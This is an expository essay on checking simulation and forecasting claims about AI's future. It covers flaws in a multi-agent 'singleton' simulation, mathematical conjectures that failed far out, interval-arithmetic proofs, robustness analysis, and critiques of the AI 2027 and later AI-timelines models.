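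The model changes below T, which may be why the agents did not sink. The derivation uses the same negative β for the agent's whole path, even when shocks carry it below the threshold. In Langley's default settings, β is 0.5 below T, so the smaller an agent gets, the faster it grows in percentage terms. This pushes a sinking agent back up towards T, where it has another chance to explode. An agent with a fixed share of the resources would eventually explode with probability 1, although the wait gets longer as the noise grows stronger. The probabilities in the table therefore do not apply to the model with a threshold. The withdrawn claim may be true of that model given unlimited time, but 300 runs of finite length could not have shown it.

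The line of code that applies the shocks could also change the result. Let h be the step and Z a random draw from the standard normal distribution. A program can add σ·S·√h·Z to capability at each step, or it can multiply capability by exp(σ·√h·Z). The two methods give similar results over short runs when σ is small, but only the first includes the drag. With the second, the noise factor becomes exp(σW), the integral is infinite, and an agent with a negative β explodes with probability 1 at every noise level. A program that used the second method would simulate a different model from the one in the derivation, and its 300 successes out of 300 would be correct for that model.

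The first line can also make capability negative, which leaves S^1.3 undefined. If σ = 1 and h = 0.1, this happens when a shock is more than 3.2 standard deviations below average. With shocks alone, a given agent's capability becomes negative in about 11 per cent of runs of 150 steps. A programmer who sees the resulting errors will probably add a floor that stops capability from falling below some small positive number. A floor can distort the results as much as a cap can, because agents whose capability would have collapsed can instead recover. NASA requires modellers to record and explain any warnings and error messages that appear during a run.

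The tester can avoid the cap by simulating S^(−|β|), the variable from the proof of Theorem 3.4, which reaches zero when the agent explodes. The tester can then count explosions directly and check whether the count changes as the step shrinks.

NASA also requires a record of each defect from discovery to resolution, so that people who rely on the results know about it. Langley's preprint corrects the claim about noise, but the blog post has no correction notice and still includes the claim that noise did not prevent a singleton "even once".

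### What counts as a singleton

After a run ends, the modeller needs a rule for deciding whether it produced a singleton. *Solution verification*, a chapter in Oberkampf and Roy's textbook on scientific computing, includes this kind of processing in what a modeller must check. The chapter defines the question as whether a simulation is accurate enough for its intended use, which depends on the inputs, the solution itself, and anything done to the output.

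*Godlike Causal Eventuality* reports that one agent achieved "absolute dominance" in each noise run but does not give the rule for deciding this. In other experiments, including those on coalitions, Langley measures how long one agent takes to become ten times as capable as the others. This is a reasonable shortcut without noise, because Langley found that complete dominance follows almost immediately after a tenfold lead, and an agent that has fallen behind under the same growth equation can't catch up. The shortcut is less reliable with strong noise, which can let an agent that has fallen behind catch up.

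A null model is a version of the simulation without the mechanism that is supposed to explain the result. If the result still appears in the null model, the result is not evidence for the mechanism. Here the null model has no growth, competition for resources or threshold, so the two agents' capabilities change only through independent random shocks.

The logarithm of the ratio between them is then a pure random walk, whose variance increases by 2σ² per unit of time. A tenfold lead for either agent means that the logarithm has moved 2.3 away from zero, since ln 10 is about 2.3. At σ = 1, its standard deviation after 15 time units is √30, or about 5.5, so it has plenty of room to wander that far. The standard formula for a random walk leaving an interval gives the chance that it does so at some point within those 15 units:

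| σ | Null runs with a tenfold lead by t = 15 |
|---|---|
| 0.079 | practically none |
| 0.234 | about 15 per cent |
| 1 | about 99.9 per cent |

If the noise runs used a tenfold rule over a similar period, the result at σ = 1 would be almost no evidence about singletons, because noise alone would produce a "singleton" in nearly every run. The null model also predicts that, at this noise level, the agent with the 10 per cent advantage will reach a tenfold lead first in 52 per cent of runs. Langley reported 47 per cent, and a gap of that size could easily arise by chance in 300 runs.

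The results at lower noise levels are harder to attribute to noise. At σ = 0.234, shocks alone would produce a tenfold lead in only about 45 of 300 runs, but Langley's program reported a singleton in all 300. Something other than noise must have driven the agents apart, most likely the growth equation or the competition for resources. To find out whether the threshold was responsible, Langley would need a second null model that keeps everything except the threshold. The post makes this comparison for a race without noise. Repeating it at each noise level would show when the threshold's effect can no longer be distinguished from the shocks.

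Stopping rules can hide the same problem. Many programs stop a run as soon as one agent meets the criterion for winning, which saves computing time but means that no one sees whether the lead later disappears. In the null model at σ = 1, half of all tenfold leads vanish completely within about six time units, and all of them vanish eventually. If the program checked the ratio only at t = 15, it would find a tenfold lead in 67 per cent of null runs instead of 99.9 per cent. Neither figure is evidence of a singleton in Langley's sense, because the ratio in a random walk keeps returning to 1.

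A better test would continue each run after the criterion is met, record whether the lead keeps growing, and report the null model's success rate beside the main result. Raising the criterion from tenfold to a millionfold would help over short periods but not over long ones, since a random walk eventually passes any finite limit.

### What 300 successes can show

Even if the code is right and the program counts only genuine singletons, the 300 runs could still miss a rare failure, as could the 200 ten-agent runs. If each run has a probability p of failing, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent runs is (1 − p)^300. This is about 5 per cent when p is 0.01, so any failure rate above 1 per cent would have produced at least one failure with a probability of more than 95 per cent. By the statistical rule of three, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate after n runs without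 a failure is roughly 3/n.

By this rule, ruling out a failure rate of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 runs, and one in a million takes about 3 million. Langley's toy model needs little enough compute to run that many times, but no finite number of runs lowers the limit to zero.

The runs also have to be independent. If a program resets its random number generator to the same starting value before each run, it will produce the same run 300 times, and the upper bound from the rule of three will be far too low because it rests on a single case. Printing the first few random numbers from each run is enough to catch this.

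The limit applies only to the distribution the program sampled, which here is one noise level and one rule for choosing the starting capabilities and the model's other settings. Langley's 300 runs at σ = 0.001 therefore add no evidence about σ = 1, although the post presents the runs at all noise levels as support for the same conclusion.

The rule does not cover σ = 2, where *Godlike Causal Eventuality* reports no runs. In a simpler model, where an agent starts at 3 under a single negative β, the formula puts the probability of failure between about 1 and 21 per cent at σ = 1 and between 67 and 93 per cent at σ = 2, depending on the agent's share of the resources. Failure in that model goes from fairly uncommon to the usual outcome just beyond the highest noise level that Langley tested. Thirty runs at σ = 2 would almost certainly have revealed this change, which another 30,000 runs at σ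 = 0.234 would not have revealed.

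## When numerical evidence can stand in for a proof

Mathematicians have often checked a pattern in thousands or even trillions of cases before anyone could prove or refute it. Later work settled some of these questions, so researchers can compare the numerical evidence with the truth. Nobody can yet make that comparison for a theory of AI's distant future.

### Two patterns that fail very far out

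In 1919 George Pólya made a conjecture about how many prime factors whole numbers have, counting repeats. For example, 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three. L(x) is the number of whole numbers from 1 to x with an even count of prime factors (including 1, which has none) minus the number with an odd count. It is 0 at x = 2, −2 at x = 8 and 0 again at x = 10. Pólya conjectured that L(x) never rises above zero from x = 2 onwards. *The Distribution of Weighted Sums of the Liouville Function and Pólya's Conjecture* (Humphries, 2011) reports that the numerical evidence at the time went up to 1,500. The first counterexample is x = 906,150,257.

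The long delay comes from the Riemann zeta function, which encodes how the primes are distributed. L(x)/√x behaves like a constant of about −0.68 plus an infinite series of waves, one for each zero of the zeta function (a point where the function equals zero) in the upper half of the complex plane. The total becomes positive only when enough waves peak together. Each wave repeats at regular intervals of log x, so a search has to square its upper limit to cover twice as many cycles. The first counterexample is about 600,000 times as large as 1,500, but its logarithm is less than three times as large.

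A similar bias affects primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. Up to any number below 26,861, there are at least as many of them as there are primes that leave a remainder of 1. *On variants of Pólya's conjecture* (2026) notes that John Leech found the first exception at 26,861, where there is one fewer.

The Mertens conjecture took longer to disprove. It states that M(x) stays between −√x and √x for every x above 1, where M(x) is a running total like Pólya's that skips any number divisible by a square larger than 1. Franz Mertens published it in 1897 with a table of values up to 10,000 and called it very probable. Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved it in 1985 by showing that M(x)/√x goes above 1.06 and below −1.009, as *Randomness of Mobius coefficents and brownian motion* (2021) recounts. Nobody has yet found a specific x that breaks the bound, even though Greg Hurst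 has since computed M(x) for every x up to 10^16.

M(x)/√x can be written as a sum of waves. Odlyzko and te Riele looked for values of log x at which many of the largest waves nearly peak together, rather than going through the numbers in order. They then calculated a smoothed version of the sum, which can't exceed the highest peaks of M(x)/√x. The smoothed version exceeded 1, so M(x)/√x must exceed 1 somewhere.

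The peaks grow extraordinarily slowly. Kim and Nguyen (2025), in *On counterexamples to the Mertens conjecture*, discuss an estimate that Kotnik and van de Lune based on computed values, which puts their height at about ½√(log log log x), using natural logarithms:

| x | Estimated height of the peaks |
|---|---|
| 10^6 | 0.49 |
| 10^16 | 0.57 |
| 10^100 | 0.65 |
| exp(1.96 × 10^19) | 0.97 |
| exp(5.15 × 10^23) | 1.00 |

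The estimate rises by less than 0.08 between a million and ten thousand trillion. Someone who plotted the peaks over that range could easily conclude that they had levelled off.

Even people who knew the bound would fail had trouble predicting where. Kotnik and van de Lune's formula puts the first counterexample near exp(5.15 × 10^23). In about half a day on one processor core, Kim and Nguyen found a point that guarantees a counterexample below exp(1.96 × 10^19). The formula gives a height of 0.97 there, so underestimating the height by about 3 per cent was enough to make its predicted exponent about 26,000 times too high.

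### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis states that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from a well-understood set, lie on a single vertical line. Bernhard Riemann called this "very probable" in 1859, according to *The Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By 2021, Dave Platt and Tim Trudgian had confirmed it for about 12 trillion zeros. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working with the AI model Claude, released a proof written in Lean. The statement and the proof are both correct, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

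The numerical evidence supports the Riemann hypothesis, but the Mertens bound has held in about 800 times as many cases and is false. Ranking the two conjectures by their number of confirmed cases would therefore favor the false one. Even if the Riemann hypothesis were false, a counterexample would not necessarily appear among the first 12 trillion zeros, because the irregularities in the zeros' positions also grow very slowly.

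The conjectures differed in their theoretical support. G. H. Hardy had proved in 1914 that infinitely many zeros lie on the line, and Pierre Deligne proved a counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis for equations over finite number systems in the 1970s. In contrast, Albert Ingham had shown in 1942 that the Pólya and Mertens conjectures would each require exact numerical relations between the heights of the zeros, and nobody knew any reason why such relations should exist. Mathematicians therefore had good reason to doubt both conjectures well before anyone disproved them.

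Two variants of Pólya's sum, in which the contribution of each number n is divided by n^α, illustrate the same point with almost identical data. The total is negative for every x from 11 to 10^12 when α = 1/4, and never positive from 17 to 10^12 when α = 1/2. Mossinghoff and Trudgian, whose calculations Humphries describes, nevertheless conjecture that the total for α = 1/4 changes sign infinitely often and that the total for α = 1/2 never becomes positive again. With α = 1/4, the negative bias and the waves grow at the same rate, so a rare alignment of waves can overcome the bias. With α = 1/2, the bias grows in proportion to log x, while each wave stays the same size. A trillion confirming cases are much better evidence when there is reason to think failures become less likely as x grows.

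### Beliefs that fell in 2026

Sometimes the only evidence for a belief is that nobody has refuted it. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n² steps. Mathematicians believed for millennia that this was the fastest method, until a 23-year-old found a faster one in 1960, as Murtagh (2026) recounts in *Mathematicians still don’t know the fastest way to multiply numbers*. Later methods needed only about n log n steps, which experts widely took to be the limit. In October 2026 OpenAI released an algorithm that needs only about n(log n)^(1−ε) steps, where ε is 2^−182. In *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* (2026), David Harvey, who helped find the n log n method, contrasts this result with most of the other extraordinary results in the release, which "were at least supposed to be true".

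Timing experiments could not have shown the experts that a faster method existed, because, ignoring constant factors, the new method saves less than one part in 10^54 even for a number with 10^80 digits. The Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing, had a similar history. The benchmark for computing it had been n log n operations since 1965. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) explains that in November OpenAI proved that the minimum in the standard theoretical model is close to n times the square root of log n.

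Experts were less committed to the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. It comes from linear programming, which finds the best option under constraints such as limited materials. The allowed options form a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, and the simplex method finds the best one by moving along the solid's edges from corner to corner. In the 1950s, Warren Hirsch asked whether a path of at most n − d edges always connects any two corners of a solid with n faces in d dimensions. A cube satisfies this because its opposite corners are 3 edges apart, and 6 − 3 = 3. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but the known violations exceeded the limit by only about 5 per cent. Mathematicians then asked whether the number of edges needed is always at most some polynomial in n and d.

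The polynomial Hirsch conjecture says that the number of edges needed to travel between any two corners of a flat-sided solid is at most a polynomial in the solid's dimension and number of facets. OpenAI disproved it on November 24, 2026. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, recalls running an online collaboration in 2010 that tried to prove or disprove it. Most specialists would not have bet on either answer, according to Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. Huiberts got a figure of 10^(10^19) dimensions for the smallest solid in OpenAI's construction from an AI model. If there are no smaller counterexamples, no one could have found one by testing examples on a computer.

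However, small counterexamples can also escape notice. The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, is that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse if its Jacobian determinant, a measure of how much the map stretches volume near each point, is a nonzero constant. In 2026 AI helped find a counterexample, short enough for a social media post, to most versions of the conjecture (Enikos, *AI και Μαθηματικά*, 2026). Trying polynomial maps at random would have been a poor test, because almost none have a constant determinant and so almost none could have been counterexamples. A modeller who reports many successes should therefore also report how many of the trials could have failed.

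### Claims about infinite time

The rule of three can bound the failure rate of the claim that some agent gains a tenfold lead by t = 15, because the modeller can run the program to t = 15 as many times as they like. It can't do this for a claim about what happens as time or capability goes to infinity, because every run stops at a finite point.

Langley's definition of a singleton needs a claim of this kind, because it requires the capability ratio to grow without limit. In the earlier example, two agents with separate resources start at 1.1 and 1, with β = −0.3. Suppose that β returns to 0.5 once an agent's capability passes 10^12. A program that stops at Langley's cap of 10^8 produces the same output with or without this change. When it stops, the leader is about 1,060 times as capable as its rival, and the ratio is still growing.

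The outcomes differ sharply beyond the cap. If β stays at −0.3, the leader becomes infinite while its rival is still finite. If β returns to 0.5, the ratio between them peaks at about 7 million, then falls to 1.0000001 in less than 0.1 time units, because the leader slows down while its rival is still accelerating. More capped runs would not help distinguish these models.

Fluid dynamics had the same difficulty. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether smooth fluid motion under the Navier–Stokes equations could break down in finite time. A simulation can show a quantity becoming very large, but it can't show it becoming infinite. OpenAI settled the question with a proof, announced in September 2026 in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*.

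A limit can also matter less than it seems to. Huiberts notes that practical versions of the simplex method do not follow the edges exactly, and that versions that slightly shift the constraints run in polynomial time. The failure of the Hirsch conjecture therefore has little effect on them. Similarly, a singleton that emerges only after an astronomically long time might be irrelevant to any decision people face, while a thousandfold lead that lasts a year might matter a great deal.

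### How a computation becomes a proof

Ordinary numerical output is an estimate, because computers round numbers and methods such as Euler's add further errors. Interval arithmetic, which Ramon Moore developed in the 1960s, replaces each number with a range that is certain to contain the true value. The program rounds the lower end of each range down and the upper end up, so rounding can widen the range but can't exclude the true value.

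The equation dS/dt = S², starting from S = 1 at t = 0, shows how this works. The guess is that S stays between 1 and 1.2 until t = 0.1. While S is in that range, its growth rate is between 1 and 1.44, so it can rise by at most 0.144 by t = 0.1. S therefore can't reach 1.2 by then, which confirms the guess, and its value at t = 0.1 must be between 1.1 and 1.144. The exact value is 10/9, or about 1.111. One step of Euler's method gives 1.1 but doesn't provide a bound on the error.

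The next step starts from the guess that S stays between 1.1 and 1.4. The same reasoning then puts S between 1.221 and 1.340 at t = 0.2, where the exact value is 1.25. Both ranges for S are proved, but their width has already grown from 0.044 to 0.119. Shorter steps and better formulas slow this widening.

Platt and Trudgian used interval arithmetic to verify the Riemann hypothesis up to a finite height. On the critical line, where the hypothesis places all the nontrivial zeros, the zeta function has the same zeros as a related function whose values are real numbers. If the computed range for that function is entirely negative at one height and entirely positive at another, there must be a zero on the line between them. A separate theorem gives the total number of nontrivial zeros up to a given height, on or off the line. If the number found on the line equals that total, none are off the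 line. This proves the hypothesis up to that height, but not beyond it.

Warwick Tucker went further, using a finite computation to prove a statement about infinite time. In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published three equations, a simplified model of convection, whose computed solutions trace a butterfly shape without appearing to settle into a cycle. The pictures couldn't rule out a very long cycle, which would look much the same. Tucker proved in 1999 that the equations do have a chaotic attractor, a set that draws in nearby solutions and on which small differences between solutions grow.

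Tucker's proof follows solutions from one crossing of a flat surface to the next. He covered part of the surface with small rectangles and used interval arithmetic to enclose the places where solutions from each rectangle would next cross it. If the enclosure became too wide, he split the rectangle. All the solutions returned to the part he had covered. Since they must then keep returning, this check covers all future time. Tucker's program also showed that small differences in certain directions grow over repeated crossings, which rules out a stable cycle.

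Near the origin, where the equations have a stationary point, solutions can take arbitrarily long to pass, so no fixed number of time steps is enough. Tucker instead worked out formulas with strict error bounds for a small cube around that point, and used a computer for everything outside the cube.

Computation and algebra could be combined in the same way to extend Langley's two-agent result. Suppose the leader's threshold is 3 and the follower's can be anywhere between 2.3 and 3. A program could split this interval into small pieces and, for each piece, compute ranges for both agents' capabilities until both are above their thresholds and the leader's entire range is above the follower's. From then on, the division argument proves that the leader diverges first. This would cover every threshold in the interval, not just those that have been simulated. Near the tie at about 2.26, the two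 ranges would keep overlapping, and the program would report that the result is inconclusive.

### What to call an unproved result

Interval arithmetic isn't always practical, and researchers often want to publish ideas before they can prove them. In a 1993 article in the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society*, the mathematicians Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn proposed rules for doing so. They compared speculative mathematics to theoretical physics, and proof to experiment. They thought speculation was valuable but had to be labeled. They wanted authors to write "conjecture" instead of "theorem", "predict" instead of "show" and "supporting argument" instead of "proof", and to put a word such as "speculative" in the title or abstract.

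Jaffe and Quinn worried about incentives as well as errors. If someone gets the credit for a result before proving it, others have little reason to finish the proof, and people who need the result don't know whether they can rely on it. Jaffe and Quinn therefore wanted to reserve a large share of the credit for whoever supplied the proof. One of their examples was William Thurston's work on three-dimensional spaces, for which he had not published a full proof.

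Thurston replied in 1994 in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, arguing that the purpose of mathematics is to help people understand it, and that counting theorems misses much of what mathematicians contribute. Early in his career, he quickly proved many results about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, and other mathematicians left the field. When he worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put more effort into teaching his way of thinking, and a community grew that could use, check and extend it. He thought mathematics is reliable mainly because people think carefully and critically about ideas, and less because of formal checking.

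Later work supported Thurston's mathematical judgement. Others published detailed proofs of the result that Jaffe and Quinn had criticised, and Grigori Perelman's work of 2002 and 2003 established Thurston's more general conjecture. But Thurston relied on a community of specialists who could test his ideas against many known examples. Theories about competing superintelligences have no comparable community and no known examples to test them against, so a reader depends much more on the author's labels.

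The proof of the Riemann hypothesis raises Thurston's concern in a new form. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) notes that the checks establish what the code proves but do not explain the proof, and that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Mathematicians can now rely on the result while they work out why it is true. Most theories of AI's future instead offer an intuitive story about why the result should hold, but no complete proof.

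Langley's blog post only partly meets Jaffe and Quinn's 1993 standards for labelling claims. Langley correctly labels the proof sketches and the many-agent conjecture, but also uses "one always wins" and "inevitable", which is wording appropriate to a theorem. Under those standards, Langley would present the claim that one agent wins as a prediction and the simulations as evidence for it.

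## Changing the parameters and the structure of a model

A modeller can test a result by changing the model that produced it. Some changes affect only a parameter, such as α in Langley's rule for sharing resources. Others affect a structural assumption, such as whether β ever turns negative. Langley's preprint varies α from 0.25 to 3, and Langley acknowledges that such sweeps test the equations rather than the world.

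Algebra settles the outcome of this sweep in advance. Dividing the leader's growth equation by the follower's gives

dL/dF = (L/F)^(1 + α − β)

The leader's proportional lead grows if α is larger than β, stays the same if they are equal, and shrinks if α is smaller. Above the threshold, β is −0.3 in the default settings, so the lead grows for every α in the sweep. Now remove the threshold and keep β at 0.5 throughout. For two agents that start at 1.1 and 1, the capability ratio behaves as follows:

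| α | With the threshold | Without the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | becomes infinite in finite time | shrinks towards 1 |
| 0.5 | becomes infinite in finite time | stays at 1.1 |
| 1 | becomes infinite in finite time | grows forever |
| 3 | becomes infinite in finite time | grows forever |

In the model without the threshold, α determines whether there is a singleton. Someone who swept α only in the model with the threshold would conclude that it hardly matters.

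*Godlike Causal Eventuality* also fits a formula to the results of several sweeps. It gives the time until one agent is ten times as capable as the others as roughly

2.44 · N^0.96 · α^(−0.30) · g^(−0.15) · |β|^(−0.31)

where N is the number of agents, g is the initial gap and β is the exponent above the threshold. Raising α from 0.25 to 3 roughly halves the time. But the formula contains only the size of β, so it would give the same time for 0.3 as for −0.3. It is no use for asking what happens if the decisive premise is false.

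One of Langley's experiments did change the structure, by reducing the overlap between the agents' resources from complete to none, which removes competition from the model. The average capability ratio at t = 15 fell from about 265,000 to 1,103, so a large gap opened even without competition. Langley infers that agents can coexist only if one of them can never reach a negative β. That can't be right as stated, because the other agent could still reach it and explode alone, so something has to limit both.

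### Robust theorems

The biologist Richard Levins gave the classic defence of testing a result across different models in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966). He thought no manageable model of a complicated system could be general, realistic and precise at the same time, so he argued that biologists should study a problem with several models that simplify it in different ways. If the models still led to similar results, he called the shared result a robust theorem.

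Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 to treating agreement among models as evidence that a result is true. If one of the models is true, anything they all agree on is true. But modellers rarely know that one is true, and if every model is false, the agreement may come from a false assumption that they share. If two models would agree whether or not their shared assumption is true, learning that they agree does not change the probability of that assumption.

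Michael Weisberg replied in 2006 that robustness analysis has a more modest use. Researchers can compare models to find the common structure that produces the result. The robust theorem is then that the result will follow if a real system has that structure and nothing else interferes. Researchers need observations to determine whether a real system has the structure.

Weisberg's main example comes from the predator–prey version of the Lotka–Volterra equations, in which the average number of prey depends on how fast predators die, and the average number of predators depends on how fast prey multiply. A poison that harms both species therefore raises the average number of prey and lowers the average number of predators. Weisberg and Kenneth Reisman later showed that the prey still gain relative to the predators when the prey's own numbers limit their growth, and when a simulation of individual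 animals replaces the equations. Biologists can also check this prediction in the field. When California growers sprayed citrus groves with DDT in the 1940s, they killed the ladybirds that ate the cottony cushion scale, and this pest multiplied.

### The AI 2027 timelines model

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic built a simulation to support its dates. The simulation estimates the arrival date of a "superhuman coder", which is roughly an AI that matches a leading company's best programmers and works 30 times as fast.

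The simpler of the simulation's two methods extrapolates the time horizon, a measure from METR, which evaluates AI systems. An AI has an 80 per cent time horizon of one hour if it succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take skilled humans an hour. The simulation starts with a horizon of 15 minutes, and the forecasters' central estimate is that it takes 4.5 months to double. They gave about 40 per cent probability to exponential growth, in which every doubling takes equally long, and about 40 per cent to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before.

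On the superexponential curve, the doublings take 4.5 months, then 4.05, then about 3.6, and so on. Infinitely many of them fit into 4.5/0.1 = 45 months. After t months the horizon is

15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58)

This is the growth equation again, with β at about −0.15.

The computational physicist titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, pointed out in June 2025 that the date of infinity depends only on the first doubling time and the 10 per cent. The AI's current ability has no effect on it. The table shows how long each curve takes to reach a horizon of 2,048 hours, about a year of full-time work:

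| Starting horizon | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 59 months | 34 months |
| 15 milliseconds | 130 months | 43 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 220 months | 45 months |

An AI that could manage only 15-millisecond tasks would be useless, but on the superexponential curve it is just nine months behind.

The full simulation mixes several curves and adds other delays and speed-ups. titotal reports that when a Reddit user ran it with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. In another test, using only the superexponential runs, changing the starting horizon from 15 milliseconds to 4 hours barely moved the result. Lifland accepted that this was probably wrong. He explained that the team would have thought superexponential growth much less likely if AI had been so weak, so they had in effect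 chosen those settings with the current horizon in mind. His point is fair, because changing one input at a time may produce a combination that nobody would believe. It also means that the early dates depended much more on the chosen curve than on the measured ability of AI.

To show how much the choice of curve matters, titotal fitted two curves to METR's data. Both have three parameters, grow faster than exponentially, and fit almost equally well. One gives an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. titotal then drew six curves that someone could defend with a plausible story, and found when each reaches the forecasters' thresholds for a superhuman coder. Jurkovic's threshold was a horizon of 1.5 months and Lifland's was 10 years.

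| Curve | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Superexponential, doublings shorten by 20 per cent | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027* superexponential, with AI speeding up research | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Exponential at the 2024–2025 rate | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| titotal's alternative to the superexponential | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| Exponential at METR's long-run rate | 2031 | 2035 |
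| Logistic, levelling off at 10 hours | never | never |

Moving the threshold from 1.5 months to 10 years delays the date by at most about four years, whereas changing the curve can move the date from 2026 to never. Parameters can also matter, since the two exponential curves have the same form and differ mainly in doubling time, but give dates about four to six years apart.

### Errors conceded and conclusions defended

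titotal also compared the write-up with the code. The forecasters' preferred method begins with RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. The write-up fits an S-shaped curve to past scores to predict when AI will reach 1.5, the estimated score of the best human. The code contains no such fit, and the forecasters typed in their own dates instead. Lifland said the fit had informed those dates, but Jurkovic's most likely date fell outside the fit's 80 per cent range. titotal made a mistake here as well, at first accusing the write-up of leaving the parameter out and then finding it in a table.

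The S-shaped curve needs a ceiling, and the forecasters set it at 2.0. They tried values from 1.75 to 2.25 and reported that the forecast hardly changed. But all these ceilings are above the target of 1.5. With a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never reach the target. A sensitivity test has to include values at which the conclusion could fail, or give a reason for excluding them. The forecasters had a reason for rejecting very low ceilings, because fitting the ceiling to the data gave a maximum of about 0.5, when known solutions already scored 1.0.

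A graph that the *AI 2027* team had shared as its prediction also did not come from the model. Its caption said that each doubling gets 15 per cent easier, while the code used 10 per cent. Even the "exponential" case was not exponential, because the simulation assumed in every case that AI would speed up AI research. When titotal ran that part of the model backwards, the implied speed of research was about 0.6 times the reference speed in 2022 and 1.1 times in 2025. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3 to 30 per cent.

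Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. They agreed that the graph did not represent the model, dropped one of their arguments for superexponential growth, promised to correct several unclear passages and awarded titotal a $500 bounty. They did not accept that the forecast had failed. In an updated version, the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 was still 25 to 40 per cent, which they continued to call a serious possibility. They argued that a forecaster must include important factors even without data on them, and that publishing the least bad model available lets others find its faults.

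That last argument is sound, but it is a better reason to publish the model than to believe it, because the best available forecast can still be a poor one.

### A five-year shift

The successor model came out in December 2025. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the predicted date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031 when both models used Lifland's median settings and superexponential growth. New parameter estimates account for about one year of the delay, including 0.6 years from slower-than-expected growth in time horizons. Lower projections for computing power and staff account for another year.

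The remaining three years of delay come mostly from changes to the model's structure. The old model counted researchers' labour but not the computing power their experiments need, and including it made the forecast a year later. The other two years come from a lower estimate of how much AI assistance would speed up progress. The old model had ignored diminishing returns, so an AI that doubled the speed of research would have doubled the growth rate of software efficiency forever. The team had not noticed this assumption. A bug had also exaggerated how much AI would help before it reached the superhuman level.

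The AI Futures Project kept the superexponential curve. Kokotajlo reports that switching to an exponential trend, with his other settings unchanged, delays the automation of coding by five years, to 2034. If he also uses the faster doubling time of recent years, about four months, the date becomes 2030. Seeing only one of these changes would mislead a reader about how much the curve matters.

The new model has 33 parameters. Thomas Kwa reports in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* that one of them, the "doubling difficulty growth factor", can move the date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049. This factor sets whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier or harder. One value makes the curve exponential, and others make it reach infinity. Langley's β is similar. Turning a structural choice into a parameter makes it easier to test,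 but a modest-looking range for the parameter may then hide a choice between very different futures.

### A model with eight parameters

Kwa's own model, from February 2026, has eight parameters and does not use time horizons. It has two equations:

dS/dt = (L/(1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1−β)

f = σ(v · (log(C·S) − log E))

S is software efficiency, or how much AI performance a given amount of computing power buys. L is the number of human researchers, C is computing power, and f is the fraction of AI research tasks that AI can do. C·S is effective compute, and E is the level of effective compute at which f is one half. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1, and v sets how steep the curve is. As in Jones's model of technology, β is positive. The parameter α, which is unrelated to Langley's α, measures the returns to labour, and ζ measures the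 returns to computing power.

Humans work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so they can put twice as much labour into each of those tasks if f is 0.5, and 100 times as much if f is 0.99. But α is only about 0.2 in the middle of Kwa's range, so a hundredfold increase in labour multiplies research output by about 2.5. Computing power grows by a factor of 2.6 a year until 2029, which alone nearly doubles research output every year if ζ is 0.7.

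The steepness v is much less certain. Kwa puts 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2, so going from 50 to 99 per cent automation takes between a thousandfold and a 240-million-fold increase in effective compute.

Kwa's median date for 99 per cent automation of AI research is late 2032, or mid-2032 in another passage of the note. Most of that result follows from the starting assumptions. Kwa assumes that in January 2026 software efficiency is growing fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so effective compute is growing 13-fold. If f starts at 0.375 and 1/v is 2.85, the midpoints of Kwa's ranges, continued growth at that rate would give 99 per cent automation in about September 2031. The rest of the model delays that date by about a year.

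Ideally, Kwa would test the model by starting it at an earlier date and comparing its output with what happened. METR explains that such a backtest probably isn't feasible. The model is mainly about AI automating AI research, and there was very little of that before 2025. Kwa could use the older data to test the growth of software and computing power, but not the feedback between automation and research.

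### What agreement between the models shows

Kwa concludes that the AI Futures Model is "fairly robust to simplifications", and suspects that any reasonable timelines model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. The dates are close. With Lifland's settings, the AI Futures Model predicts that coding will be automated in late 2030, which he moves to mid-2032 after allowing for factors outside the model. But the milestones differ, since coding is only part of AI research.

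Orzack and Sober's objection has some force here because Kwa built the smaller model from the larger one. The smaller model's projection of computing power after 2030 approximates the AI Futures Model's, and Kwa took the parameter ranges from other timelines models and informal inquiries. Both models use effective compute as the main measure of progress and assume that more of it keeps automating more tasks. Neither treats a shortage of training data as a separate limit. If AI companies ran out of useful data in 2028, both forecasts could be too early for the same reason.

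The agreement is informative in Weisberg's sense, because Kwa removed superexponential time horizons, full automation and a separate skill of choosing good experiments, and still got a date in the early 2030s. Rejecting the superexponential curve is therefore not enough to dismiss that date. A critic has to dispute how fast effective compute will grow or how much automation it will produce, and observers can collect evidence on both.

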